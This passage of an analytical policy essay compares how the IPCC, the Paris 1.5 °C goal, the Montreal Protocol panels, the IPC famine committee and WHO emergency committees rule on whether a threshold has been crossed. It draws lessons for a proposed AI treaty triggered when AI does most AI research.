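Emissions might have risen even faster without the IPCC, so their increase does not prove that it had no influence. But a country pays the full cost of its own emissions cuts and receives only a small part of the benefit, so it may accept every finding in an IPCC report and still prefer that others act. Better science cannot remove that incentive. An AI treaty could fail for the same reason, even if a panel's ruling were sound. A government might agree that AI was doing most AI research and still refuse to pause because it expected its rivals to carry on. The treaty would therefore also need a way to show each party that the others had stopped, which no panel could provide by certifying the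 milestone.

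## How government approval changes IPCC summaries

Supporters of the IPCC's line-by-line approval usually concede that it slows the work and softens the text, but argue that governments then find it hard to disown what they have approved. Studies of the drafts suggest that they are only partly right about the softening. Their argument that governments find it hard to disown the text already looked doubtful after Katowice, and events in 2026 have weakened it further.

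### From outline to approved text

Governments influence IPCC reports long before there is a text to approve. De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, points out that they first decide whether to have a report and when it should appear. They then approve an outline prepared at a scoping meeting. Governments and other organisations nominate authors. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that the Bureau, a group of experts that oversees the work, chooses among the nominees for expertise and for a balance of regions, genders and disciplines.

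Experts review the first draft of the chapters, and both experts and governments review the second. Review editors, who do not write the text, supervise this stage. Under the IPCC (2024) rules on authors' roles, they must make sure that an annex describes any significant remaining scientific disagreement, but the lead authors are responsible for the final wording.

IPCC authors send governments a draft of the summary. Governments comment in writing, the authors revise the draft over weeks or months, and then they meet for several days to go through it sentence by sentence. If a delegation objects to a sentence, the authors explain it or propose another version, and the sentence goes in only when nobody objects. The summary must be consistent with the underlying report, so authors can refuse wording that contradicts it. According to Energy Daily's *IPCC must consider alternate policy views*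 (2014), governments can question the phrasing and the choice of findings but cannot change scientific facts.

These rules protect authors much better against false additions than against the removal of true statements. Howard's *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (2014) quotes Charles Kolstad, a Stanford economist and IPCC author, as saying that "any diplomat can veto any sentence". Representatives of 107 countries attended the 2014 session on climate mitigation in Berlin, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). If each country had independently had a 1% chance of blocking a given sentence, that sentence would have survived about a third of the time (0.99^107 ≈ 0.34).

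Governments approve only the summary line by line. They "accept" the chapters as a whole. An IPCC (2024) fact sheet defines acceptance as agreeing that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. After acceptance, authors can make substantive changes to the chapters only to keep them consistent with the approved summary, and must list those changes in writing. A government can therefore keep a finding it dislikes out of the summary fairly easily, but would struggle to get it removed from the chapters.

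### Comparing drafts with approved summaries

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the approved versions of all eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. The fifth assessment's summaries went from an average of 8,309 words to 10,518.

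Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 changes to one summary, on the impacts of climate change. The summary's writers had made 598 of them before the session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 were made during it. The earlier changes were mostly meant to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. Those made in the session were more often meant to add examples or make the text more relevant to policy. Changing how heavily a finding was qualified made up about 6% of the purposes they assigned to the session's changes, and 5% of those they assigned to the earlier ones. If governments had spent the week adding caveats, the difference would probably be bigger.

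The averages hide some large cuts, as a selection of politically sensitive passages from the fifth assessment shows.

| Passage | Words in draft | Words approved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed temperature rise | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| International cooperation | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Synthesis report's box on Article 2 of the climate convention | 156 | 0 | −100% |

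The last row is the most relevant to a certifier because the "dangerous" level in Article 2, though undefined, is about the closest thing the convention has to a threshold. But governments had been able to approve a similar box in the impacts summary earlier that year, after long discussion, and the box grew by a third.

The passage on cumulative emissions also survived serious opposition from China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil in September 2013. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the IPCC took up the idea of a carbon budget, reports that it was the last part of that summary to be approved. The chapter's authors had heard rumours of trouble and prepared the supporting text with unusual care. Authors who expect opposition may therefore strengthen the case for a finding, although others may drop it before any government sees it.

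Comparing drafts cannot reveal a finding that authors dropped in advance, and word counts cannot show whether a longer passage makes its point more strongly or obscures it. The classification of changes covers only one summary, and three of the four people who carried out the study had helped edit the report it summarizes. They were well placed to know why each change was made, but they also had some reason to think well of the process.

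People who watch the sessions can see which government asked for a change, something word counts cannot show. For example, EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* used the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reporting to argue that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia had weakened the summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report. However, observers tend to remember the dramatic sentences and may miss deals made outside the main room.

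### The country groups removed in 2014

The best-known deletions happened in Berlin in April 2014. The draft summary on mitigation sorted countries into four groups by income and showed each group's emissions. Rich countries' emissions had begun to flatten while those of upper-middle-income countries grew quickly. According to David Victor, one of the report's authors, Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that objected. Governments could not agree before time ran out, and the summary lost three figures and ten panels from other figures.

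Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the work on international cooperation, complained that getting that section approved had required deleting almost 75% of it. He called the result "a summary by policy-makers, not a summary for them". Mach and colleagues measured a 66% cut, which is close enough to make his account believable.

That July, *Science* published three responses, all by researchers who had helped write the mitigation report. Victor and two colleagues argued that a few countries could block findings on which many scientists agreed. Victor told Howard that ideally he would separate diplomats from scientists more firmly, but he could not imagine governments accepting it.

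Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation*, thought this reading too simple. They wanted to keep government approval, because it distinguishes an IPCC summary from other technical reports, and to have scientists and officials discuss earlier how to present politically loaded data. Victor doubted that this would help. Reviewers had sent about 38,000 comments during the report's preparation, and almost none gave any sign of the coming fight over country data.

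Some governments had feared that the groupings would put them at a disadvantage in the coming negotiations. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx thought the summary was still scientifically credible, but wanted future reports to set out competing perspectives on policy instead of avoiding them.

The three sides largely agreed on what had happened but disagreed about whether grouping countries by income was a finding or a political choice. It was probably both, because the emissions data were sound, but a different grouping, or a chart of emissions since 1850, would have made other countries look responsible. A panel that reported how far AI had automated research would face a similar choice, because a chart by country would draw attention to the United States and a chart by company would draw attention to three or four firms.

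Howard's and similar accounts come from people who were present and had lost or defended something there, and the episode attracted attention because it was extreme. It shows that approval can remove a well-supported finding, but not how often this happens. The damage was also limited because the deleted material remained in the full report, as Pidcock (2014) notes in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*.

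If governments remove one figure from an IPCC summary, readers still have the rest of the summary and the full report. But if governments must give a yes-or-no ruling on the sentence "AI now does most AI research at frontier developers" and cannot agree, there is no ruling, and the obligations that depend on it do not begin. Under a consensus rule, a single state could therefore block those obligations by refusing to agree.

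### Understatement before governments see the text

Some pressure towards caution would remain even if governments were removed from the process. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that scientists themselves tend to "err on the side of least drama", because they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

Earlier studies compared IPCC projections with what later happened. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but the actual rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres. For the 2007 report, the scientists writing it, rather than governments, decided to leave any future acceleration in ice-sheet loss out of their main estimate because they could not model how fast the great ice sheets might break up. They estimated a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards,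 some scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists about why this happens. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, thought IPCC authors had often expected worse outcomes than they published. Several people remembered what happened to colleagues who raised an alarm. In 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warm, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

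The pattern is suggestive, but the sample is small and several of the comparisons use the same data. The IPCC has also erred by overstating. Its 1990 report overestimated warming, and its most notorious error, a claim in the 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, was an exaggeration. That claim appeared in a chapter, not in the summary that governments had gone through line by line. Checking projections against outcomes can show that they were too low, but not whether the cause was scientists' temperament, fear of attack, the search for consensus or just poor models.

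If the tendency is real, it matters more for a certifier than for an assessor. Suppose a treaty required a "yes" once the probability that AI had reached a milestone passed 20%. Experts who privately believed 30% but published a cautious 15% would give the wrong ruling, even if no government had changed the text. Bommasani notes that IPCC authors use standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, which helps readers see how sure they are. This does not help much if the authors understate the likelihoods. As a remedy, the certifier could ask each expert to submit a probability privately before the group discussed it, and then publish the median.

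### The seventh report's timetable

Because governments control the timetable, they can avoid a finding without disputing it. The IPCC's seventh assessment, now under way, has three main reports, on climate science, impacts and mitigation. The second global stocktake under the Paris Agreement ends in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports published in time for it, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, according to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*.

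The countries that want more time say it would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden on reviewers and let more countries take part. These reasons may be sincere. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) points out that the authors were selected only in August 2025 and that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. But several of these countries are among the largest exporters or importers of fossil fuels, and critics have concluded that they want the delay to protect their fossil fuel interests. *Timing of Climate Science Reports Ignites a Hot Fight at U.N. Talks* (Harlan and Friedman, 2026) quotes Al Gore, the former American vice president, accusing Saudi Arabia of trying to destroy the IPCC.

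In October 2026, governments met in Addis Ababa and failed to agree on a report schedule for the sixth time in nearly three years. Bomzan lists the four remaining options. Under all four, the climate science report would appear in April or May 2028. The mitigation report, which is always last, would appear between September 2028 and July 2029, so governments are deadlocked over a difference of at most ten months. None of the options would deliver all three reports before the stocktake's technical phase ends.

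The dispute also spread to the budget, because some countries thought certain budget proposals favoured a particular timetable. Without a budget for 2027, the IPCC's secretariat could not have spent the money it already had. Early on 4 December, after an online meeting, governments agreed on a partial budget, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". Fewer than 10 African countries managed to join the meeting, according to a negotiator from Chad quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

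Governments postponed the decision on the timetable again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The delay may have ruled out finishing the reports by the end of 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting reported Skea's warning that governments had to choose a timetable before the end of 2026 to meet that date.

Governments would be unlikely to spend three years arguing about when the reports appear if they could simply ignore them, which suggests that approved summaries are hard to disown. But it also means that a government can delay a finding instead of rejecting it, with few consequences for itself. A ten-month delay would be very long at the pace of AI progress.

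### The American withdrawal

In January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC, along with the climate convention and dozens of other international bodies. Only a few years earlier, American delegates had approved the summaries of the sixth assessment and, if EcoWatch's account is right, weakened the last of them. The authors' concessions secured American consent to that text but did not keep the country in the IPCC.

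The administration seems no friendlier now. After the climate talks in Turkey in November, Trump wrote that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'*, found that the group had done none of this and that Trump was most likely distorting new emissions scenarios proposed by other scientists.

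Trump claimed in a social media post that the UN body itself had taken back the science. He did not claim that the United States had never agreed to it, which would have been easy to refute. This might mean that the IPCC's conclusions still matter even to its opponents, but a single post is weak evidence of that.

Approval probably makes disowning a finding more embarrassing for the officials who gave it, and it lets other countries quote the finding back at them. It does much less to bind a later government that campaigned against the whole process. An AI treaty's trigger might not be met for years, so the government facing the ruling could easily be different from the one that signed.

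### What the AI panels gain and lose without approval

No government approves the text of the Safety Report or the UN Panel's reports. The main advantage for a binding finding is that a state facing heavy obligations cannot veto the sentence that would impose them. The experts can also publish when they are ready. The UN Panel's brief on the OpenAI incident came out 26 days after the main evidence, and it is hard to imagine 107 governments agreeing on it in that time, particularly with the United States among them.

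The main loss without government approval is that no government has accepted the finding in advance as a fair account of the evidence. The American record suggests that this loss is smaller than defenders of the IPCC might think, but scientific agreement is also weaker in AI. A government that rejected a finding about AI research automation could probably find respected researchers to support its position, whereas one that rejected an IPCC finding would have to dispute decades of accumulated consensus. Bommasani, writing before the UN Panel existed, considers the Safety Report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. He thinks it should continue to identify existing agreement among scientists and leave forming new agreement to others.

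Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to build that consensus. He concedes that the conference depends heavily on AI industry funding, but believes conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. That seems optimistic for a ruling that could stop the conference's sponsors from training models, though it may be true for general policy advice.

A treaty could adapt the IPCC's acceptance procedure instead of its line-by-line approval. The certifier would publish its ruling, which would take effect after, say, 30 days unless two thirds of the parties voted to reject it as an unfair reading of the evidence. Governments could object, but no single one could block or rewrite the ruling. The two-thirds rule would not work for a treaty between only the United States and China, since either could claim that its own objection should be enough. The two would have to agree beforehand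 that a ruling stood even if one of them rejected it. The unhappy party could still withdraw, so the treaty would need a notice period long enough for the obligations to have some effect before it left.

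## Who decides when warming has passed 1.5 °C

The 1.5 °C figure in the Paris Agreement is probably the best-known scientific threshold in any treaty, but nobody has the job of ruling on whether the world has passed it. Governments accepted the figure after years of pressure from island states, without agreeing on how to measure it. Scientists largely agree on how warm the planet is, but they can still give opposite answers about whether warming has passed 1.5 °C.

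### A number without a definition

Article 2 of the Paris Agreement sets limits on the rise in "global average temperature" above "pre-industrial levels". Article 1 defines only "Convention", "Conference of the Parties" and "Party", and otherwise adopts the definitions in the 1992 UN climate convention, none of which covers either phrase. The agreement does not specify which years count as pre-industrial, over how long a period to average the temperature, or who should announce the result.

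The amount of warming reported depends on the baseline. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, compares today's carbon dioxide with the level in 1750 but today's temperature with the average for 1850–1900, because few thermometer records go back further. If governments adopted an earlier baseline that was 0.1 °C cooler, every later warming figure would rise by 0.1 °C.

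Governments have partly settled the averaging period. At their 2022 climate conference, they noted in a UNFCCC decision text that progress on the goal is measured "over a period of decades". That rules out a single year but leaves open whether to use 20 years or 30. Most scientists follow the IPCC and use 20. The University of Leeds' *Leaders must agree on how to measure 1.5 °C of global warming* points out that there is still no formally agreed way to define the current level of warming for the Paris Agreement. Governments do not seem to be in a hurry to agree on one. In 2024 they postponed for a year the question of whether to continue their periodic reviews of the temperature goal, according to the UNFCCC's *Periodic review of the long-term global goal under the Convention*.

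### Why one hot year does not count

Global temperature rises and falls from year to year around its long-term trend. The largest swings come from El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the tropical Pacific in which the ocean releases heat into the air. *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) found that the hottest months of earlier strong El Niños were about 0.35 to 0.45 °C above the trend. November 2026 reached 2.05 °C, which was 0.59 °C above the trend. The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026) explains below its headline that the treaty's goals refer to warming over decades. The long-term trend was at 1.48 °C.

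A 20-year average removes most of these swings, but it describes the middle of the period and not the end. If warming rises steadily by *r* degrees a year, then

average of the past 20 years ≈ current level − 10*r*

If warming continues at 0.03 °C a year, close to the recent rate, the average of the past 20 years will trail the underlying warming by 0.3 °C. It will still be 1.2 °C when the underlying warming reaches 1.5 °C, and will take another ten years to reach 1.5 °C itself. Hausfather dates the crossing of 1 °C to 2011, using the average for 2001 to 2020, so nobody could have confirmed it by this method until the end of 2020. On current trends, Hausfather expects the crossing of 1.5 °C to be dated to between 2026 and 2029. The last of the data needed to confirm this would arrive roughly between 2036 and 2039.

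This delay already affects official figures. At the end of the global stocktake in Dubai in 2023, governments noted warming of "about 1.1 °C". Betts, Belcher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approaching 1.5°C* that this was the average for 2011–2020, so it was out of date when governments adopted it.

### Opposite answers for the same years

The WMO put 2024 at 1.55 °C above the 1850–1900 average, give or take 0.13 °C, according to the Korean news report 정 (2026), *'전례 없는' '극단' '최악' '가중'*. That range, 1.42 to 1.68 °C, includes the 1.5 °C threshold. If it is a 95% range and the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that 2024 was above 1.5 °C was about 77%. A certifier would have confirmed that 2024 passed the threshold if its treaty required a probability of 50%, but not if it required 90%.

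Long-term warming was lower. In January 2026, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the EU's Copernicus climate service, put it at about 1.4 °C, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Extending Hausfather's trend back to the middle of 2024 also gives about 1.4 °C. The temperature for 2024 was therefore above 1.5 °C while long-term warming was still below it, and Article 2 as it stands can reasonably be read as referring to either measure.

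The following year, 2025, was cooler, at 1.43 °C with the same margin of error, according to the WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026). The average for 2023 to 2025 does not settle whether warming has passed 1.5 °C either. The WMO combined eight datasets and got 1.48 °C. ECMWF found an average above 1.5 °C, according to Global Government Forum's *Global warming could breach 1.5°C more than a decade earlier than predicted* (2026).

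The figures for 2026 also differ, though mostly because they cover different months. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) gives about 1.47 °C for January to September, before most of the warming from El Niño. In early November, with October's data in, Copernicus said the full year was virtually certain to exceed 1.5 °C, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). Hausfather expects about 1.6 °C in ERA5, the Copernicus dataset.

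| Measure | Warming since 1850–1900 | Above 1.5 °C? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, combined datasets | 1.55 °C (± 0.13) | Probably |
| 2025, combined datasets | 1.43 °C (± 0.13) | Probably not |
| Average of 2023–2025, combined datasets | 1.48 °C (± 0.13) | Too close to call |
| Average of 2023–2025, Copernicus | More than 1.5 °C | Yes |
| January–September 2026, combined datasets | 1.47 °C (± 0.13) | Too close to call |
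| All of 2026, Copernicus data | About 1.6 °C (expected) | Yes |
| Long-term level, late 2026 | 1.4 to 1.5 °C | Not quite |

None of these groups has made an obvious mistake. Hausfather notes that datasets have differed by as much as 0.1 °C in recent years, so some datasets may not show November 2026 above 2 °C. ERA5 begins in 1940, so its users need other records for the 1850–1900 baseline. A difference of 0.1 °C is small for a measurement of the whole planet, but at the recent rate it equals about three years of warming.

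### Combining observations with forecasts

In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Richard Betts, a climate scientist at Britain's Met Office, and nine colleagues proposed a way to avoid the ten-year wait. They would keep the 20-year average but centre it on the present, combining observations from the past ten years with forecasts or model projections for the next ten. The University of Exeter quotes Betts as warning that relying on the past 20 years alone would create "a decade of otherwise preventable delay".

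Suppose warming has just reached 1.5 °C and is rising by 0.3 °C a decade. The past ten years average 1.35 °C, the next ten should average 1.65 °C, and the mean of the two is 1.5 °C. The method therefore identifies the crossing in the year it happens.

Half of the evidence does not exist yet. A government that disliked the result could blame the models, and a large volcanic eruption could cool the planet for a year or two and make the projection wrong. But ordinary forecast errors would have little effect on the result. If the planet warmed by 0.4 °C over the next decade instead of 0.3 °C, the combined average would change by only 0.025 °C, or about ten months of warming at the lower rate. An error of that size is much better than waiting ten years for the remaining measurements.

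Betts and colleagues also want any measure to identify a crossing immediately. In their supplement to the *Nature* article, they compare several indicators by the current warming each gives and the year each passed 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 °C. This is a sensible way to choose a definition, because people can examine how each candidate would have performed at earlier levels of warming that are no longer disputed.

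### What one year above the line implies

Since 2024, researchers have asked whether a single year above 1.5 °C can serve as an early warning that the 20-year average is reaching that level. Bevacqua and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A year above 1.5 °C* that it can, unless countries cut emissions very sharply. For lower thresholds, from 0.6 to 1.0 °C, the first single year above the threshold always fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached it.

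The finding is imprecise because the relevant 20 years could have begun in 2024 or years earlier. If they began in 2024, they will end in 2043 and their midpoint will be at the end of 2033. Whether 2024 belongs to such a period also depends partly on what governments do next, since higher emissions over the coming decade make it more likely (Climate Analytics, 2025). A certifier in 2024 would have needed a forecast of climate policy to say whether the period had begun.

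*Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach* uses climate models to interpret a run of hot months. By June 2024, each of the previous 12 months had been at least 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. In the models, the long-term average has usually crossed 1.5 °C well before such a run. So either the real long-term average had already crossed 1.5 °C, or the climate was behaving differently from the models. Discover Magazine summarised the study as finding that a long-term crossing would probably come before 2029.

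When nobody has the authority to rule on whether warming has passed 1.5 °C, press coverage can go further than the research. The Insurance Journal headline *It's 'Virtually Certain' the World Has Already Breached 1.5C Warming Limit* (2025) presented the crossing as close to settled. But according to Eos, the researchers stressed that neither study meant the world had already breached the Paris limit.

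A rule based on several hot years might work better. *An early warning of the risks of crossing global warming thresholds* estimates that, under current policies, one year above 1.5 °C can come up to 12 years before human-caused warming reaches that level. Once any three years have exceeded 1.5 °C, the chance that human-caused warming has reached it is 90% to 100%. In the Copernicus data, 2024 was the first such year and 2026 will almost certainly be the second. Hausfather expects 2027 to be hotter still, so the three-year rule would probably be met in early 2028. In the WMO's combined figures, only 2024 has exceeded 1.5 °C so far.

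Other recent estimates fall in the same few years. *Global warming less than 1.5°C is already a thing of the past* (Ten Brinke, 2026) describes one study that dates the crossing to 2028 and another that dates it to 2029. The second study also found that current warming is already statistically indistinguishable from 1.5 °C. In September 2026, a UN report called exceeding the limit within the next few years "unavoidable" (Mogensen, *U.N. admits exceeding 1.5-degree-Celsius global warming target is 'unavoidable'*). The report was a forecast, and no treaty had asked the UN body behind it for a ruling, but it may be the closest thing to an official announcement before the 2030s.

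### A public quantity without an arbiter

Temperature should be one of the easier things to certify. The figures are public, and several groups produce them independently with only small differences. Governments could name the WMO as arbiter, adopt the method of Betts and colleagues, and find out every January whether warming has passed 1.5 °C.

Governments have had little reason to agree on an arbiter, because no duty in the Paris Agreement begins, ends or changes when warming passes 1.5 °C. The lack of one is therefore weak evidence that they could not agree on an arbiter for AI, since they may never have seriously tried to agree on one for warming.

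If rich countries had to pay $100 billion a year into a fund once warming passed 1.5 °C, the recipients would say that this happened in 2024. The rich countries would insist on a completed 20-year average, which would delay the first payment until at least 2036 and save them $1.2 trillion. Each side could find respectable climate scientists to support its definition, and neither would have to dispute the temperature data.

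An AI treaty would have this problem from the start, since its obligations would depend on when a milestone was reached, and it would lack most of the advantages of measuring temperature. If a company reported that AI did 45% of its research, there would not be seven other datasets to check that figure against. Agreeing on a definition would still be worthwhile, but it would not by itself give outsiders anything to measure.

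The drafters would also need to choose an averaging period. As with warming, the average of a steadily rising quantity over a past period lags by about half that period. If a certifier used AI's average share of research over 12 months, its ruling would come about six months late. During those six months, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have grown almost threefold, at Anthropic's estimate of a doubling every four months. A three-month average would lag by only about six weeks, but a brief burst of automated work, such as the 800 software fixes Claude made in one month, could push the average over the threshold.

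Forecasts could shorten the delay, as Betts and colleagues propose for temperature. Anthropic's declaration in November also relied partly on a forecast. But forecasting works for the climate because the rate of warming changes slowly. The UN Panel's estimates of the doubling time for AI agents' task length range from four to seven months, so a forecast of AI progress could easily determine the ruling by itself.

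The clause should also specify what happens if the measured value falls again. Annual warming was above 1.5 °C in 2024 and below it in 2025, according to the WMO's central estimates. If a pause in AI training had depended on an annual figure like this, companies would have had to stop for a year and could then have resumed, although nothing important had changed. The treaty should either keep the obligations in force once they have begun or set a lower level at which they end.

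## Expert bodies whose findings trigger action

Experts in some fields issue findings that prompt governments to act, though nobody rules on whether warming has passed 1.5 °C. Four such groups come closer to certification than the IPCC does: the assessment panels of the Montreal Protocol on ozone, the committee that reviews findings of famine, the emergency committees of the World Health Organization (WHO), and the scientific panel that helps enforce the EU's AI Act. Only the famine committee says in its own name whether a numerical threshold has been met, and no legal duty depends on its answer.

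### Ozone reports and binding votes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At least every four years, its parties must assess whether the limits are adequate. At least a year before each assessment, they convene expert panels, which have a year to report on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of doing without the chemicals.

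Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties can respond to these reports with "adjustments". They can change the figure that rates how much damage a chemical does, or order deeper cuts in chemicals that the treaty already controls. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The result is "binding on all Parties", according to the treaty text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, so a government that voted no has to comply or leave the treaty. The parties have always reached consensus, perhaps partly because everyone knows that a holdout could be outvoted.

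No climate treaty lets its parties bind a reluctant minority in this way. But the ozone treaty's experts don't certify anything. The treaty sets no level of ozone loss that triggers cuts, and the parties may do nothing after an alarming report. They can also adjust controls only on substances the treaty already lists. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

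Adjustments are slow by AI standards. The secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting that votes on it. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* records that the parties adopted one set in Vienna on 7 December 1995 and that it took effect on 5 August 1996. The process took about 14 months, counting the six months' notice but not the time the experts needed.

The Vienna meeting also lowered the damage rating of methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests, from 0.7 to 0.6, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. A rating of 1 means a gas is as harmful, tonne for tonne, as the refrigerant CFC-11. The 1998 scientific assessment put the figure at about 0.4. The parties kept 0.6, and later assessments raised their estimates most of the way back to it. Like the fixed warming potentials under Kyoto, the treaty's figure was sometimes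 out of date, but countries could use it for planning.

Methyl bromide also caused the protocol's most awkward dispute over expert advice. Richer countries had agreed to stop using it by 2005, except for "critical" uses with no feasible alternative, and a committee of experts examined each request for an exemption. The United States asked to keep 39% of its 1991 consumption, largely for growers of crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The parties could not agree at their meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, but settled on 35% at an extraordinary meeting the following March. The experts could determine whether another treatment killed the pests in a given soil, but it was harder to keep politics out of judging whether a grower could afford it. The word "critical" was vague enough for both sides to argue their case, and "most AI research" would be too.

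The ozone panels can compare countries' mandatory reports on production and trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with air samples, which scientists can collect without a company's permission. An AI certifier would have no equivalent check. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although countries were supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

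### Famine, defined by three numbers

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC, unrelated to the IPCC) is a five-phase scale of hunger that UN agencies, aid groups and governments use together. Its last phase is famine, and an area must pass three thresholds to qualify:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children between six months and five years old are acutely malnourished, judging by their weight for their height, or at least 15% are, judging by the circumference of their upper arm.
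- At least two people in every 10,000, or four in every 10,000 children under five, die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In an area of 500,000 people, the last threshold means 100 such deaths a day. These deaths are very hard to count where health services have collapsed, so the IPC accepts two grades of evidence. "Solid" evidence requires good data on all three criteria. "Reasonable" evidence requires clear data on only two, if analysts can infer that the area has probably passed the third threshold. When the data point to famine, the Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent specialists, checks the analysis before publication.

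The committee confirmed a famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City, on 22 August 2025, a week after the end of the period its data covered (1 July to 15 August). The data on food and malnutrition were clear. Deaths were harder to count, but the IPC judged it reasonable to conclude that the area had probably met the threshold for deaths too, as The Independent reported. Israel severely limits access to Gaza, which made it difficult to gather data, according to PBS.

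Israel rejected the finding. In a report that September, COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) listed the 15% arm-measurement threshold first among the flaws they alleged. (COGAT is the Israeli military body that coordinates civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories.) They also said that a formal response from the IPC only introduced new problems. The IPC's explanation for using 15% instead of 30%, quoted by The JC, is that the two measurements capture different things and so need different thresholds. Its technical manual allows both, and it had used arm measurements in findings on South Sudan in 2020 and Sudan in 2024. Thomas, in *Israel's claim IPC changed methodology is false, famine expert says*, reports that Alex de Waal, a famine specialist who runs the World Peace Foundation, also said the thresholds had not changed. De Waal accused Israel of refusing to permit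 data collection and then complaining about the data.

The charge that the IPC changed the famine threshold for Gaza looks weak, given the earlier cases. The complaint about the quality of the evidence is stronger. *Israel Rebukes Gaza Famine Designation by Multi-Agency Global Body* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that the finding rested on "reasonable" and not "solid" evidence, as the IPC had itself disclosed. In December, the IPC Famine Review Committee published *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025), partly to address claims about its August analysis. By then a ceasefire had let in more food, and the IPC no longer classified any part of Gaza as in famine.

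Two of these rules would be worth copying into an AI treaty. First, the IPC's manual included a substitute measurement, with its own threshold, before the dispute began. If analysts had chosen one in August 2025, the accusation would have been much harder to answer. Second, the lower grade of evidence stops anyone who controls access from blocking a finding just by keeping investigators out. A frontier developer could similarly refuse to open its records, but it might prefer to cooperate if the treaty allowed a ruling on indirect evidence, such as staffing and use of computing power.

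The committee could also point to earlier famines where analysts had applied the same rules, which a new AI certifier could not do.

The finding had no automatic legal effect. UN agencies responded the same day with appeals for food, medicine and an end to the fighting (United Nations (2025)). The laws of war forbid starving civilians whether or not anyone has found a famine. The government concerned does not have to accept the finding, either. Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, the day before a report that famine there was spreading. Even so, findings of famine are rare and attract donors and press attention, which gives governments reason enough to fight them.

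A warning can also look wrong if it prompts action that prevents what it predicted. In March 2024 the IPC called famine in Gaza "imminent". A temporary surge in aid from May to August then offered some relief, according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine*. The warning may have helped to bring in that aid, but people who remember only that famine did not arrive that summer will trust the next warning less. An AI certifier that ruled early enough for a pause to work would face the same suspicion.

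### Health emergencies and the week lost in January 2020

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, the WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially need a coordinated response. None of these conditions is numerical. The Director-General, whom member states elect, makes the decision after consulting an emergency committee of outside experts.

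The evidence comes mostly from the affected country. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may qualify, and must answer the WHO's requests for verification just as quickly. The WHO cannot send inspectors without an invitation.

A WHO emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to consider a new coronavirus in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Its members were divided, and several thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because the only alternative was to declare nothing. They suggested creating an intermediate level of alert. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did not declare an emergency. When the committee reconvened on 30 January, it advised him to declare one, and he did. In that week, China's confirmed cases rose from 557 to 7,711, although some of the increase reflected better testing.

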